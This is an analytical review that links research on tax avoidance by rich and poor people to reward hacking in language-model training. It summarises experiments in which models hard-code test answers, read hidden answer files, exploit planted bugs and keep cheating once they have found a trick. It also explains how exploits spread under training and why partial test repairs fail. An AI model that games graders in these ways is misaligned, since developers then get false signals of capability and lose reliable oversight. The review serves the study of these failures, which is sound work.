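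Alstadsæter and Jacob followed every Swedish company and 6.6% of the population from 2000 to 2008. After the reform, more than a quarter of new closely held companies looked like vehicles for tax avoidance, an increase of more than 11 percentage points. Owners who channelled pay through such companies reported less labour income and more capital income, while their total income before tax stayed the same. This suggests they were relabelling income they already had.

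Incentives clearly mattered. When a person's income crossed the threshold for the higher rate of income tax, their chance of owning an empty company the next year rose by 1.6 percentage points, roughly double the usual level. But an incentive was usually not enough. In 2005 about 17% of employees would have gained from turning pay into dividends, but fewer than 0.5% of taxpayers had the kind of company that would let them do it.

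Differences in access explain some of this gap, because an employee cannot decide alone to take her salary as dividends. Consultants and accountants, who can more easily sell their work through a company, used these methods more than public employees did.

Awareness seems to explain another part. People with a business degree were 4.5 percentage points more likely to own a holding company, against an average of about 6%. People born in Sweden were more likely to shift income than immigrants, who may find the tax code harder to read. In towns where more people owned avoidance companies, other residents were more likely to set one up the following year. After Alstadsæter and Jacob presented the research, some economists in the audience told them they now planned to use the methods themselves.

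None of these measures captures awareness alone. People who already want to run a company are more likely to study business, and a town may have many avoidance companies because one accountant sets them up. That accountant would still be spreading the exploit, but by selling expertise rather than by word of mouth.

Education seems to have the opposite relationship with illegal evasion. Alstadsæter and Jacob contrast their results with Henrik Kleven and others' 2011 study of Danish tax audits, in which better-educated people were less likely to evade tax. Education may make people more worried about breaking the law, or more careful not to get caught. So the skill explanation fits legal avoidance better than simple evasion. Higher tax rates went with more avoidance in Sweden but had no effect on whether self-employed Danes evaded.

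### A tax credit that poorer people exploit

If knowledge matters more than wealth, poor people should exploit a rule when the exploit is cheap and their neighbours know about it. Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Emmanuel Saez (2013) found this in *Using Differences in Knowledge Across Neighborhoods to Uncover the Impacts of the EITC on Earnings*. The EITC, or Earned Income Tax Credit, is an American payment to low-income workers. As earnings rise, it grows, then stays level and then shrinks.

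In 2009 a family with two children received a credit of 40 cents for each dollar earned, up to a maximum of $5,028 at earnings of $12,570. A self-employed mother who earned $9,000 could claim to have earned $12,570 and receive $1,428 more. She would owe about $500 more in payroll tax, so she would gain more than $900. This exploit is unusual because she gains by overstating her income. It costs nothing to set up, and she only has to know which number to report.

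Chetty, Friedman and Saez used the tax records of everyone eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit from 1996 to 2009. In some neighbourhoods many self-employed people reported exactly the income that brought the largest refund, and in others hardly anyone did. They treat the share who did so as a measure of how well people in an area understand the credit.

Local bunching could also have other causes, such as weaker norms of honesty or more work paid in cash. Evidence from people who moved helps to separate these explanations. People who moved to areas with more bunching began to report incomes closer to the best amount, while those who moved to areas with less bunching kept reporting as they had before. If people were following local norms of honesty, the second group should have become more honest. Knowledge fits better, because people who have learned a trick still know it after they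 move. Some may have learned it from a tax preparer rather than a neighbour.

The research also found some honest responses. When a first child made people eligible for a larger credit, their wage earnings rose more in areas where people knew more about the credit. Wages are hard to misreport, so these people were probably working more to increase their credit.

Richer people cannot exploit the credit, because they earn too much to claim it. Those who do exploit it have low incomes, so a low income does not make people unwilling or unable to game a rule. The fixed-cost explanation also predicts this result, since no set-up fee keeps small actors out. But the differences between neighbourhoods need a further explanation, because the form and the possible gain are the same across the country. A fixed cost could produce those differences only if it includes the effort of finding out about the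 credit, which is smaller when the neighbours already know about it.

### Executives and accountants who change clients

The effect of hired expertise is hard to measure because people who hire good advisers differ from people who don't. One solution is to follow an expert from one client to another. If clients' tax bills fall after she arrives, she is probably part of the reason.

In *The Effects of Executives on Corporate Tax Avoidance* (2010), Scott Dyreng, Michelle Hanlon and Edward Maydew tracked 908 executives who moved between American companies. They estimated each executive's effect on the effective tax rate, the tax a company reports as a share of its profit before tax. Because a constant feature of a company, such as having factories abroad, affects the rate under every executive, the researchers could separate it from the executives' own effects. A company's effective tax rate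 differed by about 11% between the quarter of executives with the highest tax rates and the quarter with the lowest.

The difference may not come from skill. Alstadsæter and Jacob note that Dyreng and his co-authors could not find common characteristics, such as a particular education, that explained which executives reduced taxes. Few chief executives work out tax strategies themselves. An executive might lower the bill by hiring better tax lawyers or by telling the existing ones to take more risks. A board that wants the company to pay less tax may also choose an executive known for reducing it, in which case the change would have begun with the board.

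Eric Zwick (2021), in *The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity*, looked at tax preparers instead. American law has often let companies that make a loss reclaim tax they paid on earlier profits. Suppose a small firm paid $20,000 in tax last year and has now lost more than it earned then. It can reclaim the $20,000 at once or use the loss to reduce future tax. A firm that may never make a profit again should usually take the money now. In 1.2 million records from the population of corporate tax returns, only 37% of eligible firms claimed the refund. A simple comparison of costs and benefits could not explain the low take-up.

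Zwick examined what happened when firms switched tax preparers, or when their preparer died or moved away. More sophisticated preparers made small firms more likely to claim refunds. The deaths are the most important evidence because firms don't choose when they happen, whereas a firm may switch preparers because it already wants to pursue refunds.

Congress intended firms to claim this refund, so claiming it is not rule exploitation. The study still shows how expert help affects firms facing the same tax rules and potential gain. If firms miss refunds that the law openly offers, they are likely to miss obscure loopholes too, unless a specialist points them out.

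### When money buys the skill

An adviser's fee buys skill, but it is also a fixed cost, so it is worth paying only for clients with a lot at stake. Suppose an adviser charges $20,000 a year and saves each client 2% of income. Working alone, a person of average ability saves 0.5% and a very able person saves 1%. The table shows what each person keeps, after subtracting the adviser's fee where hiring one is worthwhile.

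| Income | Average ability | High ability | Who hires the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $2,500 | $5,000 | Neither |
| $1.5 million | $10,000 | $15,000 | Only the person of average ability |
| $10 million | $180,000 | $180,000 | Both |

At $500,000, the abler person saves twice as much as the person of average ability. At $10 million, ability makes no difference, because both have the same adviser. The person of average ability hires help sooner because she has more to gain from it. A person's own ability should therefore matter most among people who are too poor to hire an adviser or whose affairs are too simple to need one. The Swedish evidence on ability comes from such people, most of whom fill in their own tax returns.

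The share of income saved rises from 0.5% or 1% in the first row to 1.8% after the fee in the last. Each explanation describes this rise correctly. The richer people have more skill because they have an adviser. They have the adviser because they can spread a fixed fee over a larger income, and the fee is worth paying because they have more at stake.

The remedies still differ. A fee of $2,000 would remove most of the gradient because people with $500,000 would start using the scheme, while a ban on the scheme would remove it by making the rich save less. A free course on tax law would help people with $500,000 but not those with $10 million.

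Advisers also differ in quality, and the best ones are likely to work for the richest clients. An adviser who can save one percentage point more than his rivals is worth an extra $10,000 a year to someone with an income of $1 million and an extra $1 million to someone with $100 million. The richer client can therefore outbid the other. The skill that clients hire would then keep rising with income even among people who all have advisers, although the richer clients are no cleverer. This competition for the best advisers, unlike a flat fee, could help explain why the use of elaborate schemes keeps climbing within the top 1%.

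## What skill, stakes and fixed costs become when a model is trained

Each of the three explanations has a rough counterpart in how developers train AI models. None applies directly, because a model keeps no money and hires no adviser.

### Learning from scores

A language model writes text in small pieces, choosing each one partly by chance, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Developers first train it to predict human-written text. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a person, another AI model or a program, such as a set of software tests.

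Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a very small language model with a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Each training step went as follows:

1. The algorithm drew 16 new arithmetic questions.
2. The model wrote eight answers to each question.
3. A grader scored each answer for correctness.
4. The algorithm compared each score with the average for the same question. The difference is the answer's advantage.
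5. The algorithm changed the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Step 5 is one update. Each training run had 100 updates, which took 12,800 answers.

A grader can measure only part of what a developer wants. Suppose a developer asks a model to repair a program that sorts lists, and scores the result with five tests. If the model writes the five expected answers into the program, the program passes every test and scores 1. It still can't sort any other list, so its real value to the developer is 0. This is a simple case of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between real value and score the proxy gap. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models routinely write test answers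 into programs and play down problems with their work.

Optimization pressure is how strongly training pushes a model towards whatever scores well, through the number and size of its updates. Wang and colleagues argue that strong pressure drives a model towards unusual outputs, whose scores are a poor guide to their quality. They attribute this to both the training method and the power of the model, but the two can vary separately, since a developer can train a weak model for a long time or a strong one briefly.

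### Why a tenfold reward changes nothing

Unlike the tax a person saves, a reward in reinforcement learning is only a number that the algorithm uses to calculate an update.

Suppose two of eight attempts at a task pass and score 1, while the other six score 0. GRPO normally divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the eight scores, which measures how spread out they are. The table compares this with a version in which the developer multiplies every reward by ten.

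| | A pass earns 1 | A pass earns 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.433 | 4.33 |
| Advantage of a pass, after dividing | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Advantage of a failure, after dividing | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The model receives the same update in both cases. The algorithm normalizes the scores for each task separately, so a task with a reward of 10 also gets no more weight than a task with a reward of 1.

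If the algorithm skips the division, multiplying the reward by ten multiplies each update by ten. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from a group that studies how training shapes models, points out that this has the same effect as raising the learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each step. A developer could do that without changing the rewards, so the training counterpart of stakes is optimization pressure, which depends on the updates.

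A higher score on the same task still earns an advantage, but a small improvement can earn as much as a large one. If one attempt scores 0.81 and the other seven score 0.80, the best attempt has an advantage of 2.65 after division by the standard deviation. A single pass among seven failures has the same advantage. Training can therefore reinforce an exploit that improves the score by a hundredth of a point as strongly as one that turns failure into success, whereas few people would take as much trouble to save one dollar as to save a hundred.

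The size of the reward does matter in one common setup. Developers who train on human ratings often subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and a setting called β sets the penalty's weight. If the developer doesn't normalize the rewards, larger ones make the penalty relatively weaker. Take an exploit that the original model uses once in 10,000 attempts and that scores one point more than any other answer. With β at 0.2, the model that best balances reward and penalty uses the exploit 1.5% of the time. Doubling every reward raises that to 69%.

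A prompt can also describe stakes. A user might write that a hospital depends on the program, or that the company will replace the model if the tests fail. These words may change the output, because the model learned from text in which people behave differently when a lot depends on the result. They don't change the number or size of the training updates. An experiment that varies such a prompt is therefore closer to the human stakes explanation and provides little evidence about optimization pressure.

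### Capability helps honest work too

A more capable model, like a more skilled person, is better at finding exploits, but it is also better at doing the task, so it has less to gain from an exploit.

Exploits make up a larger share of a stronger model's successes if greater capability multiplies successful exploits by more than it multiplies honest successes. Suppose 0.1% of a weak model's attempts succeed through an exploit and 20% succeed honestly, so exploits account for 0.5% of its successes. If the figures for a stronger model are 1% and 60%, the exploits' share rises to 1.6%. If its successful exploits had only doubled, to 0.2%, their share would have fallen to 0.3%.

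That comparison describes what a model does before training. What training then reinforces depends on how often each kind of attempt passes. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Honest attempts that pass | Attempted exploits that pass | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 5% | Honest work |
| Middling | 50% | 90% | The exploit, strongly |
| Strong | 95% | 98% | The exploit, weakly |
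| Has mastered the task | 100% | 100% | Neither |

A weak model fails at its exploits, for example by breaking the test file it tries to edit. A mid-level model can cheat reliably but can't yet do the work reliably, so it has the most to gain from cheating. So on a fixed set of tasks, reward hacking could rise and then fall as models improve.

The push toward exploits falls when a model masters its tasks, because training learns from differences in reward and few remain. If honest attempts pass 99% of the time, all eight attempts pass in about 92% of groups. Every attempt in those groups gets the same reward, so every advantage is zero and training doesn't reinforce an exploit among the eight. But developers have little reason to keep training a model on tasks that it always passes. If they keep moving to harder tasks, the honest success rate stays in the middle of the range while the model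 gets better at cheating, and the push toward exploits may never fall.

An experiment by Soubki and colleagues fits this account. They added a hint such as "Another person suggested D" to multiple-choice arithmetic questions, and varied how often the hint was right, from 10% to 90% of the time. The grader rewarded only correct answers. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. Copying a fairly reliable hint improves the score of a model that is bad at arithmetic, but it wouldn't help a model that never made mistakes.

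### The cost of finding an exploit

Training can't reinforce an exploit that never appears in the model's attempts. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues more generally that exploration determines which behaviors the reward evaluates. Soubki and colleagues showed this in an artificial system with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Traits associated with high reward became more common, but a trait that no action displayed could not become more or less common.

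Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a certain exploit. The chance that 5,000 attempts all miss it is 0.9999^5,000, or about 61%, so a training run of that length has about a 39% chance of finding it. That chance rises to over 99% if the run has 50,000 attempts, or if the model is ten times as likely to try the exploit on each attempt. Longer training and greater capability can therefore have the same effect on discovery.

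The number of attempts a model needs before it first finds an exploit resembles a fixed cost because it doesn't grow with later use. Once the model has learned the exploit, it can repeat it thousands of times without searching again. The developer can also copy the model's parameters to any number of machines, and every copy has the exploit. The British promoters of trust schemes, by contrast, had to set up a new legal structure for each client.

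Models may learn shortcuts more easily than they unlearn them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a study of four controlled test environments, found that some shortcuts, once learned, can spread through further training or become harder to remove.

Discovering an exploit in training is only partly like paying a fee. A taxpayer knows the price of a scheme and decides whether to pay it, but discovery depends on chance, and nobody decides whether the gain justifies the search. At a probability of 39%, about two in five otherwise identical training runs would find the exploit.

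Models can also discover exploits after deployment. If a million users each ask for one attempt, about a hundred of them will get an exploit that turns up once in 10,000 attempts. Those sessions don't change the model's parameters, so the exploit becomes a habit only if the developer later trains on records of them.

### From the first find to a habit

As a simplified rule for how an exploit spreads once training starts to reinforce it, suppose each update adds 0.1 to the exploit's log-odds. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that the model uses the exploit divided by the chance that it doesn't. A chance of one half gives log-odds of zero.

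If each update adds 0.1 to an exploit's log-odds, an exploit that starts at 1 in 10,000 (log-odds of about −9.2) reaches even odds after about 92 updates. One that starts at 1 in 100 (log-odds of about −4.6) needs about 46. The first exploit is a hundred times rarer but takes only twice as many updates. Updates of 0.2 would halve both numbers, so optimization pressure depends on the size of updates as well as their number.

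Growth under this rule looks sudden from outside. A model that starts out using the exploit in 1 in 10,000 attempts uses it in about 1% after 46 updates, 9% after 69, 50% after 92 and 91% after 115. A developer who checks a few dozen attempts at update 46 would probably not see the exploit.

The rule resembles the replicator equations that biologists use to describe how a fitter type spreads through a population. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives replicator-like equations for how individual answers become more or less likely within a strategy during reward training. But the rule assumes that every update makes the exploit more likely, including updates from batches that don't contain it. With 128 attempts per update, as in Soubki and colleagues' experiment, an exploit with a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt would appear in about one batch in 78.

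In Geodesic's toy model, the push towards an action is its advantage multiplied by the chance of sampling it, so a rare exploit's probability grows much more slowly. Adding 0.1 to the log-odds only when an attempt uses the exploit roughly captures this. The table compares the two rules.

| Starting chance | Updates to even odds, if each adds 0.1 | Attempts to even odds, if only attempts with the exploit add 0.1 |
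|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 46 | about 1,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 69 | about 10,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92 | about 105,000 |

Under the second rule, making the exploit a hundred times rarer multiplies the time by nearly a hundred. Discovery also looks less like a one-time fixed cost and more like a long, slow start, because the first find raises the chance only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 9,000. The model still needs thousands of attempts to find the exploit again, and the first seven finds take about half of the 105,000 attempts.

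Real training probably falls somewhere between these rules, and may not fit either. Both treat the exploit as a separate behavior with its own probability, but a language model's parameters affect all its behavior at once. An update that rewards one kind of cheating can make another kind more likely, even if none of the model's attempts included the second kind.

Geodesic also models a choice between three actions. Failing earns 0, honest work earns 0.8 on average because the AI can solve only 80% of the tasks, and an exploit that always works earns 1. Suppose the AI starts by failing 90% of the time, working honestly 9.9% of the time and using the exploit 0.1% of the time. The exploit earns more, but training initially reinforces honest work about 77 times as strongly because the AI tries it 99 times as often, so the AI learns honest work first. Once it works honestly nearly all the time,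 its average score is about 0.8 and only the exploit scores higher, so training slowly begins to favor the exploit. With enough updates, the AI in this setup always ends up using the exploit.

Chance makes it harder to predict whether a model will learn honest work or the exploit first. Training estimates each update from a limited number of samples, and in Geodesic's simulations some runs that should have learned honest work first happened to sample the exploit early and then stayed with it. This was more common with small batches and large updates. A developer could be reassured by one honest run and get a different result by repeating it.

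### Why varied training may favor general strategies

The examples so far concern one exploit in one kind of task, but developers train models in many environments, each with its own tasks and scoring. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait spread. A trait is anything that can be more or less common in a model's attempts, such as flattery or a habit of editing tests.

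Soubki and colleagues derive a formula of this kind, which turns out to be the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that anyone can judge from the text of an attempt, it is

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

where s is how much of the trait an attempt shows and ω is the factor by which an update changes that attempt's probability. The covariance is positive if attempts with more of the trait tend to become more likely. Suppose 10% of attempts edit the tests, and an update makes each of those 1.5 times as likely. Test-editing rises to 15%, and the covariance is 0.05, which is the same five points. The grader need not reward the trait itself. If confident wording happens to go with correct answers, training will make the model sound more confident.

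Van der Weij and co-authors predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score well and does it.

A made-up example shows how variety could do this. Suppose a developer can run 1,000 updates. A local trick, such as copying a particular file of answers, works in only one environment. It starts with odds of 1 to 99 relative to ordinary work, and each update in that environment adds 0.1 to its log-odds. Reward-seeking starts with odds of 1 to 9,999, and each update in any environment adds only 0.01 to its log-odds, but the gain carries over to all of them.

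| Odds against ordinary work after 1,000 updates | 10 environments, 100 updates each | 100 environments, 10 updates each |
|---|---|---|
| Local trick, in its own environment | about 220 to 1 | about 1 to 36 |
| Reward-seeking, everywhere | about 2.2 to 1 | about 2.2 to 1 |

When a model trains in ten environments, each local trick gets enough practice to beat reward-seeking. With a hundred environments, no trick gets enough practice, and reward-seeking wins even though it started out a hundred times rarer and grew ten times more slowly per update.

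Learning to work out what a grader rewards resembles a fixed cost spread over many uses. It takes many updates, which are worthwhile only if the model can use the result in many environments, just as a lawyer's fee is worth paying for someone with a large fortune to shelter. This is only an analogy, because no one weighs the updates against the gain. The general strategy prevails because updates in different environments all strengthen it.

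*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model in the same line of work, gives more detailed conditions for reward-seeking to take over. Reward-seeking should outperform direct skills on average and transfer between environments at least as well as they do. Under those conditions, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more training environments it needs before it takes over. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the number of environments required by about the same factor.

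The post lists several of its assumptions as unrealistic. For instance, it sorts every attempt into one of two types and assumes that ordinary improvement at a task does nothing to improve attempts that involve reward-seeking. A reader also objected that arithmetic works across many environments without being reward-seeking. Varied training should favor that kind of general skill too, so the prediction applies to general strategies as a class and does not establish how many of them are exploits. Another objection was that reward-seeking may add little where a model still needs the local skill to act on what it has worked out, in which case training would not favor it.

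### What each explanation predicts for AI

The three factors tend to occur together in AI models, as they do in rich people, because a developer may give its most capable model the most reinforcement learning, which also gives the model more chances to find exploits. The table shows what to expect if only one factor changes.

| Change | Skill | Optimization pressure | Discovery cost |
|---|---|---|---|
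| Models grow more capable | Hacking rises while the ability to cheat grows faster than honest success, and falls on tasks the models master | No change under the same training | More runs find the exploit, until nearly all do |
| Training lengthens | No change, unless training also makes the model more capable | Hacking rises steadily in every run, and rare exploits come later | Hacking jumps in runs that find the exploit and stays near zero in the others |
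| Exploits become harder to find | Only the most capable models still hack | Hacking arrives later | Fewer runs hack, but those that do hack about as much as before |

The skill column is the only one in which greater capability can reduce hacking. Predicting that more capable models will game their rewards more therefore requires assuming that tasks stay hard enough for cheating to be worthwhile. The discovery column shows a different reason to expect more hacking, which is that more capable models are more likely to find exploits, but this effect levels off. For the exploit with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being found per attempt, a tenfold improvement raises the probability of finding it in 5,000 attempts from 39% to over 99%, and further improvement hardly matters.

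Some evidence already exists on how longer training affects reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) suspected that training on outcomes was the main cause of reward-seeking. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from four stages of one training run. Later versions sided more with what they had learned their grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reward training, and did not find the effect. Steady pressure alone would predict a rise in both models if their training was similar enough. The discovery explanation allows the models to differ, but many other differences between the two training runs could also explain the results.

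The last row of the table matters to developers who repair their tests. Suppose a repair removes an exploit that the model tries once in 100 attempts but leaves one that it tries once in 10,000. Under the simplest growth rule, an exploit then takes over after 92 updates instead of 46, so a developer who also doubles the length of training gains nothing. If only attempts that use the exploit count toward its growth, takeover takes nearly 100 times as long after the same repair, and a run of ordinary length may end before the exploit takes hold. The value of a repair therefore depends heavily on how quickly a rare behavior grows in real models, which only experiments can measure.

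## Experiments on AI models that vary one factor at a time

Two studies from 2022 varied capability and training in much simpler systems than today's agents. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulations, including road traffic and an epidemic, with rewards that differed slightly from the real goal. In one, the goal was short journeys but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. A small neural network let its car join the motorway, but a larger one stopped the car on the slip road, which kept the many cars already on the motorway moving fast and left its own car stuck. More capable agents often earned more reward while doing worse on the real goal, sometimes with an abrupt change at a certain size. The researchers varied network size, fineness of control, clarity of observations and length of training, and treated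 all four as capability, although longer training is closer to optimization pressure.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, kept the two apart. They used one model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller models to imitate its ratings. They then trained a language model to please one of the imitations and checked the results against the stand-in. The true score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the change in it followed the formula

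true score = d(α − β log d)

where d grows as training moves the model further from its starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Early in training α dominates and the model improves, but later the logarithm outweighs it. Gao and his co-authors also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from training because it started out better, but its true score peaked at about the same distance and it overshot no more than the smaller one. In this experiment optimization pressure mattered a great deal, and the size of the model being trained hardly mattered.

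Language models now work as agents that read files and run programs, which gives them many more ways to cheat.

### Exploits planted in text games

Researchers usually count cheats by reading transcripts and judging what a model was doing. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* by planting the exploits themselves. They gave models text games together with a mock set of computer files. In the single-player games, they hid a file containing the answer or left a bug in the game's source code. In Wordle, where a player guesses a five-letter word, the bug fills out any guess that is too short with letters from the secret word. Software records whenever a model opens the answer file or uses the bug, and the hack rate is the share of sessions in which this happens at least once.

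The main experiments used two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus, along with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Four of the manipulations are relevant to the three explanations.

| What changed | Settings | Sessions per model and setting | Closest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the game | Five levels in each of three games | 10 per game | Skill |
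| How hard the answer file was to find | Six levels in Wordle | 30 | Fixed cost |
| Promises and threats in the instructions | Three levels in each of three games | 10 per game | Stakes |
| Memory of earlier games | Ten games of Wordle in a row | 20 | Fixed cost, paid once |

The ordinary instructions give the rules of the game but don't say whether the model may open other files. A model might open one out of curiosity, and a weak model might trigger a bug by accident. As evidence against these explanations, Roth and colleagues cite transcripts in which models describe the trick as a cheat before using it.

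### Harder tasks

To make the games harder, the researchers cut the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, raised the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. The hack rate rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games. The trend is more reliable than any single measured rate, because in batches of ten sessions, a model with a true hack rate of 30% would show a rate of 10% or less, or 50% or more, about three times in ten.

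Making a puzzle harder is much like making the player worse at puzzles, so this manipulation comes closest to a change in skill. But it also resembles a change in stakes. A model that honestly wins 90% of easy games can gain at most ten percentage points from the answer file, while one that honestly wins 20% of hard games can gain up to eighty. A model that is stuck may also look through more files and so be more likely to find the exploit. The experiment can't separate these effects.

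Describing a task as harder seems to change the hack rate less than making it harder. In the two-player games, Roth and colleagues told some models that their opponent was very weak and others that it was cutting-edge, although every model was playing a copy of itself. For most models, this changed the hack rate by less than one standard error.

Difficulty has a similar effect outside games. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) looked for correct answers that models reached by guessing or searching instead of working them out. Such shortcuts rose from 2.2% on common mathematics problems to 28.3% on Olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Some of these cases are debatable. In one, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number, and it estimated their size from the sixth root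 and tested nearby numbers. The researchers count this as a hack, but the answer is provably right because a number has only one set of prime factors.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on twenty programming tasks. More models tended to cheat on tasks whose scores varied more, and the two tasks where no model cheated were among the least variable. Scores vary most when a model passes about half the time, so this pattern fits the prediction that cheating helps most where honest success is uncertain. But cheating could also cause the variation, since an exploit that works only sometimes makes scores vary.

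### Exploits that are harder to find

Roth and colleagues varied how well the answer was hidden across six levels. At level 0 the instructions told the model where the answer file was. At level 1 the file was in the model's home folder, where a single command would list it. Levels 2 and 3 put it one and two folders down, level 4 added more decoys, and level 5 encrypted the file and kept the key in a different folder.

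The hack rate fell at each step. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened the file in every session at level 0 and in none of their 300 sessions at the other levels, even though level 1 required only one extra command.

This is the closest of the four manipulations to a change in discovery cost, but it may also change other things. A file whose location appears in the instructions may look like permitted help, so the drop from 100% to 0% could reflect what the two models treat as allowed instead of what they can find. Encryption suggests that somebody doesn't want the file opened, so level 5 may also discourage a model that has already found it. Opening an encrypted file also takes some skill. A cleaner test would hide the file more deeply without making it look more forbidden.

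A fixed cost should also matter less once a model has incurred it. In the experiment with ten games in a row, the model could see everything it had done in earlier games. Models often played several games before they first used the answer file, and after that they almost always used it again. The experiment covers only GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the other two models never cheated in this setup.

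Memory can greatly increase cheating even if a model is no more inclined to cheat. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of finding the file in any game. If each game is a separate session, it cheats in 10% of games. If it plays ten games in one session, remembers the file and uses it from then on, it cheats in about 41% of them on average.

Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", but a model that has learned where the file is doesn't need an addiction to use it again. Habit may also play a part, since language models tend to continue patterns in the text they have just produced. To separate these explanations, researchers could show a new model where the file is without any history of cheating, or keep the history and move the file.

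Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write programs, using flawed tests that it could cheat on in three ways, such as by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. The model reached a sustained hack rate of 25% after about 164 training steps. At step 180, when the rate was about 40%, the researchers copied the model and continued training the copies under different rewards.

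The researchers trained one copy on complete tests that the tricks could not pass, and its hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%. After 80 steps they brought back the flawed tests, and the rate returned to 25% in 22 steps, more than seven times as fast as the first time. While training on the complete tests, the model could still explain about as well as before how a cheating program would fool the flawed ones. So the complete tests reduced the cheating without removing what the model had learned about how to cheat.

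Blocking only some of the exploits worked less well. In three other copies, the researchers removed two of the three exploits. After 60 steps, the remaining one accounted for most of the cheating, and hack rates had risen from 40% to between 49% and 61%.

Repairs to ordinary tests can fail in the same way. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) removed the official solution to a programming task from the project's saved history, where an agent had read it. The recorded exploit no longer worked, but a copy of the hidden test was still elsewhere on the machine, and one of seven new attempts read it.

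### Promises, threats and prohibitions

Roth and colleagues tested stakes by changing the instructions. In the mildest version, they told the model to win. In the next, they promised a reward for winning and threatened punishment for losing. In the strongest, they added that another model would replace it if it failed. These changes had little effect on hack rates, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less as the pressure rose.

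That decline may be chance. Each model played 30 games per version, so even a fall from 30% to 15% would not be statistically reliable. The stronger prompts also threaten punishment for mistakes, which could make models more cautious. A model may also recognize a threat to its existence as a test.

The flat response resembles the human results in most die-roll experiments, but the comparison is weak because the model is only told about a prize and does not receive one. Changing the prompt also does not test optimization pressure.

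Prohibitions had a clearer effect. All five models cheated less when told to follow the rules, and less again when forbidden to hack, though some cheating remained. Results vary in other studies. *BAITBENCH* (2026) put optional shortcuts into machine-learning tasks, such as near-copies of the test examples in the training data. Judges classified 57% of final submissions as hacks, and a prompt that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only about six percentage points.

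Ren and colleagues had more success with an instruction that discouraged shortcuts and let the model decline to answer. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, it cut the share of correct answers from 50.6% to 37.3%, but correct answers without a shortcut fell only from 41.2% to 35.2%. The instruction therefore removed more than three-quarters of the correct answers that relied on shortcuts. Permission to decline may have helped, since the models used it on 27% of the problems.

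### Are more capable models likelier to cheat?

Roth and colleagues also tested twelve models on 21 games. The table shows how often each model cheated and how often it won games in which it did not cheat, averaged over four types of exploit.

| Model | Wins without cheating | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.3% | 9.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.9% | 25.9% |
| o3 | 56.0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.8% | 20.2% |
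| Kimi K2.5 | 55.3% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 52.6% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.3% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 51.5% | 22.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.7% | 28.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 48.4% | 10.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39.6% | 9.0% |

Honest ability and cheating are not clearly related. The correlation between the two columns is 0.33, which could easily be chance with twelve models, and it falls to 0.08 without Gemma. The win rates may also overstate some models' honest ability. If a model cheats mainly in hard games, the games left in the middle column are easier than average.

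A model's rank also depends on the exploit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never read or edited its opponent's instructions but used the planted bugs in 36% of sessions. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of sessions. Kimi K2.5 was in the middle of this table but had the lowest hack rate of the seven agents in *BAITBENCH*, at 21%, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. On the science questions Ren and colleagues studied, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 had similar accuracy (48% and 47%), but GPT-5.5 used shortcuts in 22% of its answers and Kimi K3 in 12%.

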